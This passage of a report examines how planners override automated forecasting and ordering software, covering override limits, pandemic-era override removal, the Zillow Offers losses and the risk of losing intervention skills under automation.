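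The planner therefore needs to be able to open unflagged orders, or to enter information about the fair before the software runs. If the exception screen shows only flagged orders, she can't override the others.

Automating orders also cuts off the data the flagging model needs. The firm no longer sees which orders a planner would have improved, so it won't notice if she starts getting useful news about a product she used to know nothing about. Sending her a small random sample of the automated orders to review would keep that data coming.

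### Overrides within fixed limits

A fixed limit restricts overrides by size, so nobody has to predict which ones will help, but size is a crude guide to quality. In the four-company forecasting study, large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones, yet large increases caused the worst errors. A firm with similar records might limit only increases, a one-way limit like the one on Zalando's managers.

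Limits on overrides are easier to defend when they reflect physical capacity. *A Real-Time Scalable Heuristic DSS Framework for Capacity-Constrained Retail Allocation* (2026) describes software that checks stock requests against each store's capacity before anyone finalises the dispatch. After a retailer deployed it, requests above the limit fell most, and shipments above the limit also fell. Because the software filters out excessive requests, their decline was nearly automatic. The fall in shipments is more informative, although the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison.

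In this case, the knowledge of how much a store can hold became a rule. Someone has to keep the rule up to date, because a store can take more stock than usual when its manager has cleared the back room for a busy weekend.

### Putting overrides back in a crisis

In 2020, the pandemic changed buying patterns faster than forecasting models could learn them from sales. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) describes a retail forecasting process in which staff overrode the system's forecasts and then needed rules for removing their overrides.

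Such rules are necessary because an override stays fixed while the software's forecast keeps changing. Suppose the software forecasts 300 bags of flour a week and a planner raises this to 900 when people start baking at home. A month later, the software's forecast reflects the new sales and has risen to 880. If no one removes the override, it will still be 900 when demand falls back to 350. Under the paper's rules, which staff reapplied every week, they returned to the software's forecast once it had caught up with the override. They also compared the total error of the overrides with that of the software's forecasts to find where people should keep intervening.

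A firm whose planners could not override the optimizer would have had to either change the model during the crisis or wait for the software to adjust.

### Zillow's price add-ons

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. Software estimated a home's value, pricing analysts adjusted the figure, and more software predicted how the price would move before resale. In November 2021, Zillow announced it was closing the business. *Zillows home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* reports that Zillow took a $304 million write-down and planned to cut 2,000 jobs, a quarter of its staff. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) puts the losses for 2021 at roughly $500 million.

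Former employees blame the collapse on managers who overrode the algorithm, though it looks like a case of trusting the algorithm too much. Their accounts appear in a shareholder lawsuit, the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which also quotes press interviews. These are unproven allegations, and the shareholders had a financial interest in blaming management.

According to the complaint, Zillow's offers were too low in early 2021 because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising, so it bought too few homes and made more on each than it intended. Managers then added an automatic amount to the price that the software and analysts had calculated. One former data scientist estimated that these add-ons raised offers by an average of 7% to 8% by July. Zillow reportedly aimed to make no more than 2% on resale, so on a $400,000 home, a 7% add-on would cost $28,000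 when the target profit was at most $8,000.

An analyst who priced homes for Zillow said he could change other values in his spreadsheet but not the add-on. He recalled pricing one home at $800,000 and seeing the add-on raise that by $75,000. By September, he said, 90% of offers had an add-on. When he reviewed homes that had failed to sell, he always concluded that they would have sold at his own price. Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, which gave him a motive to think so. When analysts complained, the machine-learning team told them the figures were correct.

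Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. An employee quoted by Inman (2021) said that 74% of the owners who asked for an offer were selling to Zillow, above the 50% to 60% that executives had wanted. The high acceptance rate should have been a warning that the offers were too generous.

A Bank of America review of more than 300 homes, described in Fortune (2021), also suggests that Zillow overpaid. In Austin, the prices Zillow paid implied growth of 27% a year since each home's last sale, while the local index had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. The periods differ and the recent market was unusually hot, so the gap overstates how much Zillow overpaid.

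In early 2021, Zillow executives said that homes whose owners turned down its offers later sold for within 1% of those offers. This reassured Zillow, but owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so accurate offers on the homes it didn't buy were little evidence that it had priced the homes it bought accurately.

In this report's terms, the managers made one large override and stopped the analysts from overriding it. Raising offers was reasonable when they were too low, but the analysts could no longer use their knowledge of particular homes to limit the increase. They complained on an internal chat channel instead, and the add-ons continued.

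### Losing the skill to intervene

Removing most overrides may also make the remaining ones worse. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about operators who monitor automatic industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves them to take over when something goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill, but takes away the daily practice that maintains it. She pointed out that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have this experience. Her suggestions included a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator.

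Planners may be less vulnerable than plant operators because much of what they contribute is new information, such as a street closing, which someone who rarely overrides can still report. The students who improved on a weak ordering rule in the classroom experiment weren't working planners either.

A planner may lose her sources of information before she loses her judgement. The schedulers in the field studies heard about problems from people they spoke to every day and traded favours with. If suppliers deal with a portal for two years, they may no longer think to call the buyer, and she won't know what information she is missing.

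New planners face a different problem, because they may never learn the skill at all. An article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership describes field studies in which firms introduced intelligent machines and kept trainees away from difficult work. At one investment bank, Callen Anthony found that junior analysts were increasingly separated from the senior partners who interpreted algorithm-assisted valuations. The same could happen in planning, since 55% of supply chain leaders in a survey by Gartner (2026) expected AI agents to reduce their need for entry-level hires. The survey recorded expectations and doesn't show that planning has got worse.

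Theory doesn't settle the matter. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn by doing their jobs and some later become managers. This economy can settle into a state with high or low learning, and cheaper automation has opposite effects in the two states. In the high-learning state, it raises welfare partly through learning.

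Gartner (2026) advises firms to record what experienced staff know before they leave. Such records would preserve knowledge of product weights and delivery rules better than they would preserve the habit of noticing when something is odd.

There is little direct evidence on whether planners lose skill when they have less practice. The planners in Imdahl's study had a better success rate on flagged orders (47%, compared with about 40%), but that difference reflects which orders they saw, not the effect of years with less practice. Giving planners a random sample of routine orders to review would also help here, because they would stay familiar with ordinary conditions. If their changes to those orders helped less each year, the firm would have some warning before it needed them in a crisis.
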